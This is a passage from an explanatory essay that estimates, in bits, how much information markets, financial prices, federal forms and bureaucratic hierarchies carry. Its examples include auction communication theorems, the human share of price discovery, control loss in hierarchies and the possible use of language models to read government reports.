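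The number of bits also depends on how people search for the answer. Suppose ten bidders value a painting at between $1 million and $2 million, and the seller wants to be accurate to $10,000. Sealed bids take just under 7 bits each, or 66 in all. In a rising auction, every bidder signals "in" or "out" at each price, which could take 100 rounds and 1,000 bits.

### An estimate for the United States

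The same formula gives a rough size for the market channel in the running example. If we treat a year of purchases as one round of trade and assume that 340 million Americans choose among 10,000 kinds of goods, the proposal has about 3.4 × 10¹² numbers. At 10 bits each, the message size is about 3 × 10¹³ bits.

Most of those numbers are zero, because most people buy only a small fraction of the 10,000 kinds. If a typical person buys 300 kinds in a year, recording which ones takes at most about 1,900 bits, and recording the quantities takes another 3,000. This gives an upper estimate of message entropy for the whole country of about 2 × 10¹² bits. The 10,000 and the 300 are guesses, so only the order of magnitude, 10¹², is meaningful.

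Elections carry about 6 × 10⁸ bits a year, so on these assumptions purchases carry a few thousand times as much. This ratio overstates how informative purchases are about people's wishes, because many purchases are habitual and all depend on what the buyer can afford. The prices themselves are a tiny part of the total. A list of 10,000 prices holds about 100,000 bits, and each shopper needs to read only a few lines of it.

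### Why efficient communication reveals prices

Mount and Reiter's theorem doesn't cover goods that come in whole units, such as houses or radio licences, and it leaves open whether people could find the best use of goods by a method that has nothing to do with prices. In Nisan and Segal's model, each person puts a money value on every possible way of dividing the goods, and the best division has the highest total value. They proved that any communication that always finds the best division must also reveal prices that support it.

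Suppose Ana and Ben discuss who should have a painting. If Ana's messages establish that it is worth at least $60 to her, and Ben's that it is worth at most $50 to him, the painting should go to Ana. The messages also reveal a price, since at $55 Ana would buy and Ben would not. If Ana's messages had shown only that her value was at least $40, they would not have revealed such a price, and nobody could be sure who should have the painting.

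The general proof follows the same steps:

1. When the communication ends, several valuations are still possible for each person, given what that person has said.
2. Each person spoke only from their own valuation, so any possible valuation for Ana can occur together with any possible one for Ben. The chosen division must be the best for every such pair.
3. For every other division, set each person's price for switching to it at the most they could still gain from the switch.
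4. At these prices nobody would gain by switching. The prices for any one switch cannot add up to more than zero, because then some possible pair of valuations would make that switch an improvement. A seller therefore could not earn more from it either.

Prices that meet both conditions in the last step are called supporting prices. They may differ from person to person, and the price of a pair of items need not equal the sum of their separate prices. The theorem holds even if everyone is honest, so the need for prices doesn't come from having to prevent lying.

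### A price for every bundle

Finding supporting prices can take an enormous amount of communication. Suppose a government is selling two radio licences, North and South. For one company, North alone is worth $3 million, South alone $4 million and both together $10 million, because a nationwide network attracts more customers. Describing the company's preferences takes three numbers, one for each possible bundle. With L items there are 2ᴸ − 1 possible bundles, and each could have a value unrelated to the others.

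Nisan and Segal prove that two bidders may need to communicate as much information as a full description of one bidder's preferences. They match the first company with a rival for which North is worth $6 million, South $7 million and both $10 million. Every division of the licences between the two companies is then worth $10 million in total. The supporting prices therefore have to equal the first company's values exactly, whereas the painting's price could be anywhere between $50 and $60. Each possible set of values for the first company has its own matching rival and therefore needs its own message.

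For 30 items, this means 1,073,741,823 prices. At 10 bits a price and 10 bits a second, a person would need about 50 years of waking hours to communicate them.

Accepting a worse result doesn't necessarily reduce the communication needed. With two bidders, auctioning everything as a single bundle guarantees at least half of the best total value. Nisan and Segal show that for 40 items any better guarantee takes at least 138 billion bits, which they put at 164 years of non-stop typing. For some probability distributions of bidders' values, even beating the single bundle on average takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items, though Nisan and Segal don't claim that these distributions are realistic.

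The burden shrinks when bidders' values have a simpler pattern, as the table shows for two bidders and 30 items.

| Pattern of values | Fewest numbers for the best division | What a cheaper method achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern | 1.07 billion | Half the best value, by selling one bundle |
| Each extra item adds less value | At least 155 million | Half the best value, with 60 numbers |
| Items are substitutes | 30 | Nearly the best value, with rounded prices |
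| Items are identical | 30 | Within 10% of the best, with about 100 bits |

A single price per item is enough when the items are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one never makes a bidder want less of another. The figure of 100 bits for identical items is based on the assumption that both bidders put the same value on the whole stock.

Auctions of many items still take place, and Nisan and Segal do not call them useless. They compare their result to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every set of preferences. People still hold elections, and researchers study which rules work well for the preferences voters tend to have. Nisan and Segal similarly want auction designers to say which kinds of values their designs can handle.

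### What this means for central planning

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. The message-space theorems don't rule this out. A board that posted prices and proposed trades would need the same n(k − 1) numbers as a market, and Nisan and Segal's theorem implies that it could not find the best allocation without also finding supporting prices. The theorems support Hayek's view that something like prices is indispensable, but they don't show that private markets are the only way to get them.

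These results count against a planner who tries to collect all the facts first, since revealing everything takes more communication. Hayek's other objection lies outside the theory, which assumes that people know what they want and can state it in numbers. If a shop manager can't put what she knows into words, or if it has changed by the time her report arrives, being able to send the planners more information won't help. The results for bundles show that when goods are worth more together than apart, neither markets nor planners can guarantee the best outcome with a feasible amount of communication.

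Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case because it can record local knowledge and process far more of it than a human manager. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. As long as only the managers can know their neighbourhoods' tastes, total output is higher if they own the cafés, because ownership rewards them for learning more. Once software can transfer this knowledge, headquarters can use it to coordinate the cafés, and central ownership may become more efficient. The researchers expect larger firms and less autonomy for local managers, and see early evidence of both.

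Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local owners. A café chain's expertise in marketing and supply is often at headquarters, and a local owner with a capable AI system might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm supports broad conclusions about command economies.

Prediction can reduce how much people need to communicate, just as a campaign learns little from a vote it could have guessed. Nisan and Segal note that a planner who already knew everyone's valuations would need no messages. But much of the data that could make such predictions possible comes from markets. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Walmart, which analyses detailed sales records at its headquarters. Those records show what customers chose at the prices on the shelves, so a planner who abolished prices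 would have to find another source of data.

### Wants that prices leave out

A factory trades with its customers and suppliers but not with the neighbours who breathe its smoke. In the competitive mechanism, the announcer never asks these neighbours about the smoke, so the harm to them does not affect prices. Hammond describes the usual remedy, which is to treat smoke as one more good and tax it. Somebody then has to decide whether the factory has a right to pollute or the neighbours have a right to clean air, and they cannot work that out from traders' answers. Pollution can also violate the convexity condition. Once a river has no fish left, for example, more waste does little further harm, so moderately polluting two rivers may be worse than heavily polluting one.

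Everyone gets the same amount of a public good such as a flood defence, so a single market price doesn't work, but a separate price for each person can. Suppose a flood wall costs $60 for each centimetre of height. If Ana pays $10 of that, Ben $20 and Carla $30, and at those prices all three want the same height, the result is efficient. Economists call these Lindahl prices. Tian (2001), in *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Lindahl Allocation Process*, proved that they use the smallest possible message space for economies with public goods.

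Even the smallest message space is large here, since a town of 1,000 people needs nearly 1,000 prices for one flood wall. Residents also have a reason to lie, because one who pretends not to care about floods pays less and gets almost the same wall. Hammond considers this free-rider problem hard to overcome.

Prices also leave out the wants of people who have no money. Someone with no money and nothing to sell can't buy anything, so she sends the market the same message whatever she wants. The mutual information between her wants and that message is therefore zero. The outcome can still be Pareto efficient, because feeding her would make someone else worse off.

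Among people who do have money, the market weights wants by wealth. Suppose each person spends a fixed share of their wealth on bread, and the supply of bread is fixed. The price is then

price of a loaf = (s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ) ÷ number of loaves

Here w is a person's wealth and s is the share of it they spend on bread. If one resident has $10,000 and a hundred others have $100 each, a change in the rich resident's taste for bread moves the price as much as the same change in all the others combined. In an election, the hundred would have a hundred times as many votes as the rich resident.

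Nisan and Segal's total value has the same bias, since it adds up what people would pay. If the owner of a holiday cabin would pay $500 for a stove, and a family that has only $50 would pay all of it, giving the stove to the cabin owner produces the highest total value.

Redistribution can correct this while keeping the price system. Hammond explains that, under the usual conditions, a market can reach almost any efficient allocation if somebody first transfers the right amounts of wealth between people. But the market's messages don't include which transfers to make, so that information has to come through another channel, such as a vote.

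## Whose information do financial prices now carry?

When Hayek described prices as a way of passing on what people know, people placed every order. Programs now take part in the vast majority of trades in many financial markets. Economists can estimate whose orders contribute most to price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect new information. In the world's most heavily traded currency pair, the contribution of market orders typed in by people fell from about 30% in 2008 to almost nothing in 2017. These estimates measure whose orders moved the price, not who found the facts behind the move, so the fall does not necessarily mean that prices carry less human input.

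### Separating lasting price changes from passing ones

Most exchanges keep a list of offers called an order book. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and it stays in the book until somebody accepts it or the trader cancels it. A market order trades immediately against the best available offer. The midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell serves as the current price.

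Some price changes last and others don't. A pension fund that sells a large block of shares to pay its members may push the price down until more buyers arrive. If the company loses its main customer, the price falls and stays down. Hasbrouck (1991), in *The Summary Informativeness of Stock Trades*, studied the lasting part and separated what trades contribute to it from what comes from other sources. In models of this kind,

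observed price = efficient price + pricing error

Changes in the efficient price are unpredictable and don't reverse, while the pricing error fades away. From a long record of orders and prices, the model estimates how much of the effect of an unexpected order remains once the passing part has gone. A group's information share is the fraction of the variance of lasting price changes that its orders account for:

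share = (lasting effect of one order)² × variance of the group's unexpected orders ÷ total variance of lasting changes

Suppose an unexpected order from a person moves a stock's price by 4 cents, of which 3 remain, and one from a program moves it by 2 cents, of which 1 remains. In a typical minute, one order comes from a person and nine come from programs, and each is equally likely to be a purchase or a sale. If the orders are independent, their variances add up, so people contribute 3² × 1 = 9 and programs contribute 1² × 9 = 9, each half the variance of lasting price changes. If programs then double their orders to 18 a minute, people's share falls to a third, although they trade as before and know just as much.

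An information share can be converted into bits if price changes follow a bell curve. Knowing the orders of a group with share S then reduces uncertainty about the next lasting price change by ½ log₂(1/(1 − S)) bits. This is 0.5 bits for a share of 50% and 0.16 bits for a share of 20%.

The method attributes most of the information in prices to the market that moves first. In *One Security, Many Markets*, Hasbrouck (1995) imagines a stock that trades in two markets. The price in the first changes at random, and the second copies that price two steps later with some error. If the errors have the same variance as the first market's price changes, the second market's price changes have three times that variance. The second market's information share is still zero, because every lasting price change starts in the first.

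### From keyboards to programs

*The evolution of price discovery in an electronic market* (Chaboud, Hjalmarsson and Zikes, 2020) applied this method to ten years of trading on EBS, a platform that banks use to trade currencies with one another. EBS's records show whether each trade came from a person at a keyboard, a bank's program or a trader outside the banks. Most of the outsiders were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs place and cancel orders within fractions of a second.

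Market orders accounted for about half of the lasting variation in the euro-dollar rate in 2008, but only about 20% by 2017. Almost all of the fall came from manual orders, while the shares of the two automated groups hardly changed. The share from limit orders rose from about 25% to about 50%, and the model left roughly a quarter of the variation unexplained throughout.

Manual orders fell from about 65% of the volume of market orders to about 15%, and a manual order of a given size came to move the price less. By the end of the period, a program was on at least one side of more than 95% of trading. The market also became faster, as the number of order book changes the price took to settle after a market order fell from about five to one within about three years.

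Other studies focus on high-frequency traders. *Price discovery and the cross-section of high-frequency trading* (Benos and Sagade) covers trades in 92 large British companies on the London Stock Exchange from September to December 2012. *Price Discovery without Trading* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2019) uses Canadian regulatory data that identify who placed each limit order and each market order. *HFTs and Dealer Banks* (Huang, O'Neill and colleagues, 2023), written for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, covers the pound and the Australian dollar against the US dollar from October 2012 to June 2015.

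| Study | What it counts | High-frequency traders' share |
|---|---|---|
| Benos and Sagade | Their market orders, out of all price discovery | 6% |
| Benos and Sagade | Their market orders, out of all market orders' contribution | 14% |
| Brogaard and colleagues | Their limit orders, out of all price discovery | About 30% |
| Huang and colleagues | All their orders, Australian dollar | 65% |
| Huang and colleagues | All their orders, pound | 68% |

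A talk abstract from Imperial College London, apparently for an earlier version of the Canadian study, attributes 60% to 80% of price discovery to high-frequency traders. The published article reports that these traders' limit orders contribute more than twice as much as their market orders, which implies a combined share of less than about 45%.

### Why the shares differ so much

Much of the range in the table comes from whether researchers could identify who posted the limit orders. Benos and Sagade could not, and changes in the best offers accounted for 57% of price discovery in their data. High-frequency traders probably posted many of those offers, so the 6% attributed to them is only part of what they contributed.

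A limit order can move a price without leading to a trade. Suppose a program detects good news and raises its offer to buy from $50.00 to $50.05. Other traders raise their offers too, the price climbs to $50.20, and nobody sells to the program. Only about 5% of the limit orders in the Canadian data led to a trade. Those that did were often mistakes, because a better-informed trader had accepted an offer that was too generous. Brogaard and colleagues say this explains why their earlier work, which covered only completed trades, found that prices tended to move against high-frequency traders' limit orders.

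The studies also define fast traders differently. In the British share data, the fast traders are ten independent firms, chosen with the help of the regulator's supervisors, and a bank's high-frequency desk counts among the "others". The dealer banks in the regulator's currency study also use programs to trade. Subtracting the high-frequency traders' share from 100% therefore doesn't give the human share. Of these studies, only the EBS one separates out orders that people entered by hand.

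The answer can depend on the time scale. In *Price Discovery in High Resolution*, Hasbrouck (2017) compared the American share price feeds that exchanges sell directly to traders with the consolidated tape, which combines the same prices and arrives slightly later. At one-second intervals, he could not tell their information shares apart. At intervals of 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), the direct feeds had nearly all the information. A trader using the direct feed can therefore look much better informed than one using the tape, although both are reading the same prices.

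The model of the euro-dollar rate covers only the previous 50 changes in the order book, or about half a minute. A price change that is classed as "lasting" on this basis may still turn out to be a mistake by the following week.

A more recent study grouped traders by speed alone. In *Nanosecond Microstructure*, Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp studied futures on the Euro STOXX 50, an index of large European companies, from January to August 2025. They classed an order as ultra-fast if it arrived within 1 microsecond of news of the latest trade, and as high-frequency if it took between 1 and 10 microseconds. Slower orders, whether from programs or people, formed a third group. For each order, they checked whether the price had been moving towards or away from the level it reached 15 seconds later.

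The high-frequency group predicted these movements best. The ultra-fast group was about six times as active but did no better than the slow one, and its activity rose and fell with that of slower traders. Taibi and colleagues conclude that the fastest traders mostly react to others and add little information. Their score does not measure each group's information share, and a 15-second test cannot detect knowledge that takes weeks to prove right.

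### Relaying and originating

Suppose an analyst spends three weeks studying a drug company's trial data and concludes that its new drug doesn't work. Her fund tells a bank to sell 500,000 shares, and the bank's program splits the sale into thousands of small orders on several exchanges. A high-frequency trader's program detects the selling on one exchange and lowers its offers on another before the bank's orders arrive. In a model of the second exchange, the high-frequency trader's limit orders account for most of the fall in price and manual orders for none of it, even though everything the price now reflects about the drug came from the analyst.

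The model can correct for some relaying. If cuts in the offers regularly follow sales on the same exchange, it attributes the predictable part of the cuts to the sales. But it can't do this when the signal comes from outside its data, such as from another exchange or a news service. Even when the correction works, the model credits the bank's program rather than the analyst.

In the currency market, large banks increasingly used programs over the decade to carry out big trades for investment institutions, which traders widely regard as well informed. Chaboud and colleagues explain that this left people entering mainly routine trades by hand, such as currency purchases by ordinary companies. Much of the fall in the manual share may therefore reflect a change in how institutions' orders reached the market.

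If well-informed orders moved to the banks' programs, the market orders from those programs should have gained a larger share, but they did not. The information may have moved into limit orders, since the programs' share of accepted offers rose from about 15% to almost 40%. The data can't confirm this because they don't show which group posted the offers that nobody accepted.

The regulator's currency study gives more direct evidence of relaying. After an unexpected trade by a dealer bank, high-frequency traders quickly adjusted their offers in the direction of the trade, but dealers hardly responded to high-frequency traders. A dealer's trade in pounds also had a larger lasting effect on the price, 0.31 hundredths of a percent compared with 0.25 for a high-frequency trader's. Huang and colleagues think that dealers know more because they see their clients' orders, and that high-frequency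 traders mostly bring in public information by updating their offers quickly.

Public information also comes from people, such as the staff who produce a company's earnings figures, even if a program is the first to read them. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, find that a company's earnings announcement almost always makes its share price jump, and makes jumps in other companies' prices more likely. Benos and Sagade warn that high-frequency traders might only be anticipating the trades of better-informed investors, and that their own method would still count this as a contribution.

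High-frequency traders also become cautious when upcoming news is hard to predict. In the minute before scheduled economic news, they widened the gap between their buying and selling prices for the pound by over 30%, compared with about 10% for dealer banks. On 15 January 2015, the Swiss central bank unexpectedly stopped holding down the franc. High-frequency traders withdrew almost all their offers, even for the pound and the Australian dollar, and stayed away for about half an hour while the dealer banks kept trading.

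The data processing inequality implies that a program reading only news and other traders' orders cannot provide more information about the world than those inputs contain, though it may extract more from them than anyone else has. A program that estimates a shop's sales from satellite pictures of its car park gives the market a fact that no person had provided, so it originates information in any useful sense. Information shares do not distinguish this kind of work from fast copying.

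The near-zero share of manual market orders is therefore good evidence that people's typing no longer moves this exchange rate, but weak evidence that their knowledge no longer does. People now send shorter and less frequent messages. A fund's instruction to buy or sell (1 bit) one of 4,000 companies (12 bits), in one of 1,000 quantities (10 bits) and by one of four deadlines (2 bits), is 25 bits long. It may set off thousands of orders, so dividing human input by machine orders would give a tiny number even if every order served the fund's purpose.

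The knowledge that reaches prices also comes from a small group of people. *The Informativeness of Retail and Institutional Trades* attributes about 13.5% of the daily variance in price changes to informed trades by institutions, and only 2.5% to trades by individual investors. Financial prices may therefore depend heavily on human research but carry little of what most people know.

### Does fast trading discourage research?

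If programs only relay information, prices depend on someone continuing to find it. Suppose research costing $100,000 shows a fund that a share is worth $1 more than its price. The fund wants to buy 300,000 shares, but its buying gradually pushes the price up. If it gains an average of 50 cents a share, it earns $150,000, which more than covers the cost of the research. But if programs detect the buying early and raise their prices, the average gain might fall to 30 cents. The fund would then earn only $90,000, so it would do better to skip the research.

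Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, looked for this effect in 54,879 quarterly observations of American shares. He measured how much of the information in a company's scheduled announcement was already in the price. The amount was 9% to 13% lower for each additional standard deviation of algorithmic trading, and the effect appeared up to a month before the announcement.

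An experiment by the US Securities and Exchange Commission provides stronger evidence about cause. The commission randomly selected smaller companies and raised the tick size of their shares, the smallest step by which a price can change, from 1 cent to 5 cents. Bigger steps make it harder for a program to get ahead of other traders by offering a slightly better price. Lee and Watts (2018), in *Tick Size Tolls*, found that algorithmic trading in these shares declined and investors did more research before earnings announcements. Human readers looked up more of the companies' official filings.

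Lee and Watts also found that share prices at companies with the larger tick size reflected more of each quarter's earnings news in the 60 days before its release, according to an article from Stanford's business school. The increase is more striking because a larger tick also makes trading more expensive, which should by itself discourage research. The result may not apply to the largest companies, which attract many more analysts.

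These findings are compatible with the faster price discovery on EBS, because a price can reflect everything traders know within a second even while traders are finding out less. Information shares would not show this loss, because they always add up to 100% of the lasting variation in price, however little research lies behind it.

Language models may change who does the research, since they can place orders and also read company filings and trial data. Cheaper research could offset the effect Weller found, because a fund would need a smaller profit to justify the work. But funds that rely on the same few models may also make the same mistakes. If the errors of 1,000 funds have a correlation of 0.1, the funds are equivalent to only about ten independent ones, by the formula for correlated voters. If they all misread the same drug trial, the price could stay wrong for months, and a statistical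 model that uses only the past half minute of data would count the error as information.

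## How much of what people report reaches the top of a bureaucracy?

Unlike a market, a government agency usually has to ask people what they know and then pass the answers up to someone who can act on them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that approves federal forms, estimates how long people spend answering. OMB's *Tackling the Time Tax* puts the total at 10.5 billion hours in fiscal 2023, including 6.7 billion for Treasury forms.

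OMB also keeps a running total of hours for the forms and other requests currently in force. The total was 12.3 billion hours during the 2024–25 presidential transition, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOGE target*, and 11.7 billion by 23 January 2026 (Crews, *Ten Thousand Commandments, 2026*, 2026). An analysis of OMB's data that March put it at 11.6 billion hours for more than 210 billion responses, as reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans to Spend 11.6 Billion Hours Completing Federal Compliance Forms* (2026). That averages just over three minutes per response, though an individual income tax return takes about 12 hours.

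### From hours to bits

At 10 bits a second, 11.6 billion hours of work could produce about 4 × 10¹⁴ bits a year. The forms carry far less, because the legal definition of paperwork time includes reading instructions and searching for records. It also covers records that a business only has to keep and notices it gives to its customers, so many "responses" never reach an agency.

In 12 hours, a taxpayer could transmit about 430,000 bits. But many lines on a tax return are sums of other lines, and the law fixes the tax rates. If 50 figures cannot be calculated from the rest, and each carries 10 bits, the return carries 500 bits. The tax authority already has some of this information, because employers have reported wages and banks have reported interest.

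Most answers also repeat from year to year. American Action Forum's *The Hidden Cost of Federal Paperwork* attributes about 91% of the hours to the 200 largest of some 9,400 collections, so most of the time is spent answering a small set of standard questions. If we guess that each of the 210 billion responses contains 10 bits the agency could not have predicted, the total is about 2 × 10¹² bits a year. On that guess, federal forms carry about as much information as Americans' purchases and a few thousand times as much as their votes, but the information is mainly about people's circumstances rather than what they want.

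The hours themselves can be wrong. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that three of four agencies had missed arithmetic errors or inconsistencies in their estimates. One estimate was more than 12 million hours too high, and another understated the burden by as much as $270 million. Totals can also change without any change in people's paperwork. OMB (2023) attributes a drop of nearly 2 billion hours in fiscal 2021 to re-estimates alone.

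The estimates may leave out much of the effort, too. GAO's *Administrative Burden* (2025) found that OMB does not instruct agencies to discuss the effort of learning about a programme or the stress of applying. It cites an estimate that eligible Americans fail to claim more than $140 billion in benefits each year, partly because of such burdens. People who give up before sending the form are not counted as responses, although they may need the benefits more than people who finish.

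### What happens on the way up

Gordon Tullock, an economist who had worked in the US foreign service, described in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) how information is lost on its way up a bureaucracy. A superior has less time than all of his subordinates together, so each level must condense what it receives. Subordinates who want promotion also have a reason to leave out whatever would displease the person who decides whether to promote them. Information is lost in similar ways as orders pass down, and in a large enough organization officials at the bottom may do much that nobody at the top intended.

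Downs took up the argument in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). Officials exaggerate facts that reflect well on them and play down those that don't. In his illustration, information goes through six officials who each pass on half of what they receive, so 1/64 of the original information reaches the top.

A milder loss at each level still adds up. Suppose food inspectors send in 1,000 reports and each of five levels passes on 80% of what it receives. The number of reports falls to 800, 640, 512, 410 and finally 328, so about a third reach the top.

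How much information is lost depends on what happens to the other 20%. Suppose each report classifies a project as "on track" or "in trouble", and half of all projects are in trouble. Each original report then carries 1 bit.

| What each of five levels does | Bits per project that reach the top |
|---|---|
| Loses one report in five | 0.33 |
| Changes one "in trouble" in five to "on track" | 0.19 |
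| Reverses one report in five, whichever it is | 0.004 |

Missing reports do the least damage, because the head of the agency can see they are missing. When officials only soften bad news, a report of trouble is always true, but 40% of the projects reported as on track are in trouble. Random reversals do the most damage, because after five levels a report is right only 54% of the time.

### Williamson's model of control loss

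The economist Oliver Williamson used the same compounding to explain why firms do not grow without limit. His 1967 article *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* mentions an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which a drawing of an owl became recognizably a cat after 18 people copied it, each working from the previous copy.

In Williamson's model, a firm has n levels and every manager has s subordinates. Only a fraction α of a subordinate's work serves the superior's aims, because information and instructions lose something between them. If one fully effective worker produces one unit, output is

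Q = (αs)ⁿ⁻¹

With five subordinates per manager and α = 0.8, an extra level multiplies the workforce at the bottom by five but output by only four. Pay grows faster than output, so at some point another level loses money. The most profitable number of levels is

n* = 1 + [ln(w/(P − r)) + ln(s/(s − β)) + ln(ln s/ln(αs))] ÷ ln α

w is a bottom-level worker's wage, P is the price of a unit of output, r is the unit's non-labour cost, and β is the ratio of a manager's pay to a subordinate's. Suppose w is 40% of P − r, s is 5 and β is 1.5. The formula gives about three levels when α is 0.8 and about six when it is 0.9, so a modest improvement in how well each level understands the next allows about twice as many levels.

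The model applies one α to everything that passes between levels, but the evidence is against that. In 1978 the management scholar William Ouchi published a comparison of two ways of controlling staff, based on 2,363 questionnaires covering 215 departments. Output control means judging people by measured results, such as sales, and behaviour control means watching how they work. Output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss, but behaviour control at one level had almost no connection with behaviour control at the next. Ouchi's explanation was that supervision depends on local conditions. His data concern control going down the hierarchy, but they suggest that a sales figure will pass up it with far less loss than an account of how a shop works. Such an account is the kind of local knowledge that Hayek thought planners would miss.

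### Do managers hold back bad news?

Economists have predicted that middle managers who only want the firm to succeed will report more uncertain information to their superiors in a taller hierarchy, because somebody above them will catch their mistakes. Psychologists expect managers in a taller hierarchy to report less, because they fear criticism or feel they have no influence over the outcome.

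Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) tested both predictions in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*. They studied about 10,000 assessments of proposed innovations at a large consumer goods company and found that, in some cases, managers passed fewer ideas up where the hierarchy was steeper. In the laboratory, people were much less willing to pass ideas up when they believed they had little control over the final outcome. Fear of criticism played only a minor part. But the company's managers were judging other people's ideas, and they may be more afraid to admit that their own project is failing.

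Since 2009 a public website called the IT Dashboard has shown how risky each US government agency's chief information officer considers its major technology projects, on a five-point scale. For GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2026), auditors calculated their own scores for 53 projects from the risks that the agencies had recorded internally. According to Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Finds Federal IT Risk Ratings Understated* (2026), the auditors' scores matched the officers' ratings for 27 projects, showed more risk for 24 and showed less for two, whereas honest mistakes should have gone both ways about equally often.

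In those 24 cases, somebody in the agency had written down risks that the published rating did not reflect. The ratings understated the risk for all six projects reviewed at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Agencies replied that they consider more than their lists of risks, and GAO describes its method as a yardstick, so some of the gaps may be differences of judgment. It is hard to explain the tendency to understate risk that way. GAO found the same tendency in 2016, when 60 of 95 ratings understated the risk.

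Ratings can also arrive too late to matter. Agencies had not updated 21 of the 53 ratings on schedule. The law requires a review when a project has been at high risk for four quarters in a row, but some agencies update their ratings only twice a year. Bureaucracy Times infers that the review might never happen for their projects.

### Reports under central planning

When people are judged by the numbers they report, a number may reach the top intact and still be false. During the Great Leap Forward, China's campaign for rapid industrialization, local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, cut the figure to 250 million the next year and later settled on 200 million. If officials at four levels had each added 17%, that would have been enough to turn 200 million into 375 million.

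The state based its grain purchases on the inflated figures. The 1959 harvest was only about 170 million tonnes, but the state took about 40% of it, up from about a quarter in 1957. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticized the campaign that summer and lost his post, which gave other officials another reason to keep quiet. Estimates of deaths in the famine range from about 15 million to 45 million.

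Exaggeration alone does not destroy information. If every province had added the same percentage and the planners had known it, they could have worked out the true figures. Downs described superiors who discount their subordinates' reports in this way. This correction fails when some officials exaggerate more than others, because the planners then cannot tell a good harvest from an exaggerated report.

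Chile tried to make reporting faster. In 1971 Salvador Allende's government, which was taking over much of the country's industry, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer to design a system for running it. Project Cybersyn, which the historian Eden Medina describes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), connected state-owned firms to the capital by telex. Factories were to send a few indicators every day, such as output and absences. A computer program compared each figure with its recent pattern and flagged anything unusual. The factory's managers had the first chance to fix the problem, and the system reported it to the next level up only if they did not fix it in time.

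Beer's design discarded most of what it received. A factory that reported ten indicators a day at 10 bits each would send 100 bits. If one figure in 100 set off an alert, the factory's daily record of alerts would have an entropy of 0.8 bits. The telex network proved more useful than the software. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used it to find shortages and direct the trucks that were still running. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project, so nobody learned whether the full system would have worked or whether managers would have started falsifying their daily figures.

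### Compression and ways around it

The main objection to counting lost bits is that a hierarchy is meant to discard most of the information it receives. A department head who reads for four hours every working day takes in about 1.6 × 10⁸ bits a year, at Zheng and Meister's highest estimate of 45 bits a second. Federal forms carry about 10,000 times as much, even on the low estimate of 10 bits per response. Most of that information doesn't need to go higher. For example, a clerk can approve a tax refund without telling the Treasury secretary.

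The IT Dashboard summarizes each of about 600 projects with a five-point rating, which holds at most 2.3 bits. With quarterly updates, the ratings amount to less than 6,000 bits a year, and someone could read them all in a few minutes. They would be enough for deciding which projects to investigate if they were accurate. The ratings that understated risk left out the one fact a supervisor needed, and longer reports would not necessarily have included it.

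Leaders also have other sources, and Downs recommended using overlapping ones. If a report of trouble has a 33% chance of surviving the official route, and an audit and a complaints office each have the same independent chance of finding the problem, there is a 70% chance that at least one of the three will succeed. An auditor who goes back to the original records can restore what was lost without violating the data processing inequality, as GAO did with the agencies' lists of risks. Statistical surveys, which ask people directly, and constituents' complaints to Congress both bypass the hierarchy.

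These routes work only if people in power allow them. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026) covers an 18-month audit of how DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, handled government data. Four agencies gave incomplete information and two did not engage with the auditors. dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker* listed 375 federal datasets, parts of datasets and tools that agencies ended or removed between January 2025 and October 2026. OMB is also closing the IT Dashboard. The Niskanen Center's *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* describes a less deliberate obstacle, an approval process for new questions that is so slow that agencies postpone or abandon useful ones.

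### Software that reads the reports

Language models could shorten the route to the top because they can read far more than any official. In February 2025 the US government told federal employees to list five things they had done the previous week, and NBC News reported that officials planned to have a language model assess the answers. If 2 million employees each wrote 75 words, one week's replies would hold about 7.5 × 10⁸ bits, slightly more than general elections carry in a year, and would bypass every level of management. But employees were writing to people who might fire them, so they had at least as much reason as Tullock's officials to report only what sounded good. The government dropped the exercise in August 2025.

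Language models have done well at sorting responses by theme. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and it identified nearly the same themes as officials did. Using models to write summaries is riskier. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee studied 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models in 2025 and found them nearly five times as likely as human summaries to generalize too broadly, though newer models may do better.

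An agency that uses a model to summarize the original reports for its head replaces five rounds of condensing with one. If each round preserves 80% of the content, the head would get 80% of it instead of 33%. If officials at each level use a model to summarize the summary from below, there are still five rounds.

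## How many decisions do automated systems make?

Software that summarizes reports still leaves the decision to an official, but in advertising, social media feeds and most trading, programs make the choices themselves. Companies publish very large counts of these choices. PubMatic (2026), which runs auctions for advertising space on websites and apps, processed 337 trillion "impressions" worldwide in 2025, equivalent to nearly a million for every American. PubMatic counts each chance to show an ad as an impression, and most of these chances don't lead to an ad being shown.

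### One page view, five counts

Suppose a reader opens a news article with room for one ad. According to *What is Real Time Bidding?* (Geoghegan, 2025), the site's software sends data about the reader, such as location, device and browsing history, to advertising exchanges. Each exchange broadcasts the data to buying platforms that act for advertisers. The platforms' programs decide whether to bid, and the reader sees only the winner's ad. *Reassessing where real-time bidding fits into the risk landscape*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that dozens and sometimes hundreds of companies receive the data in a single transaction.

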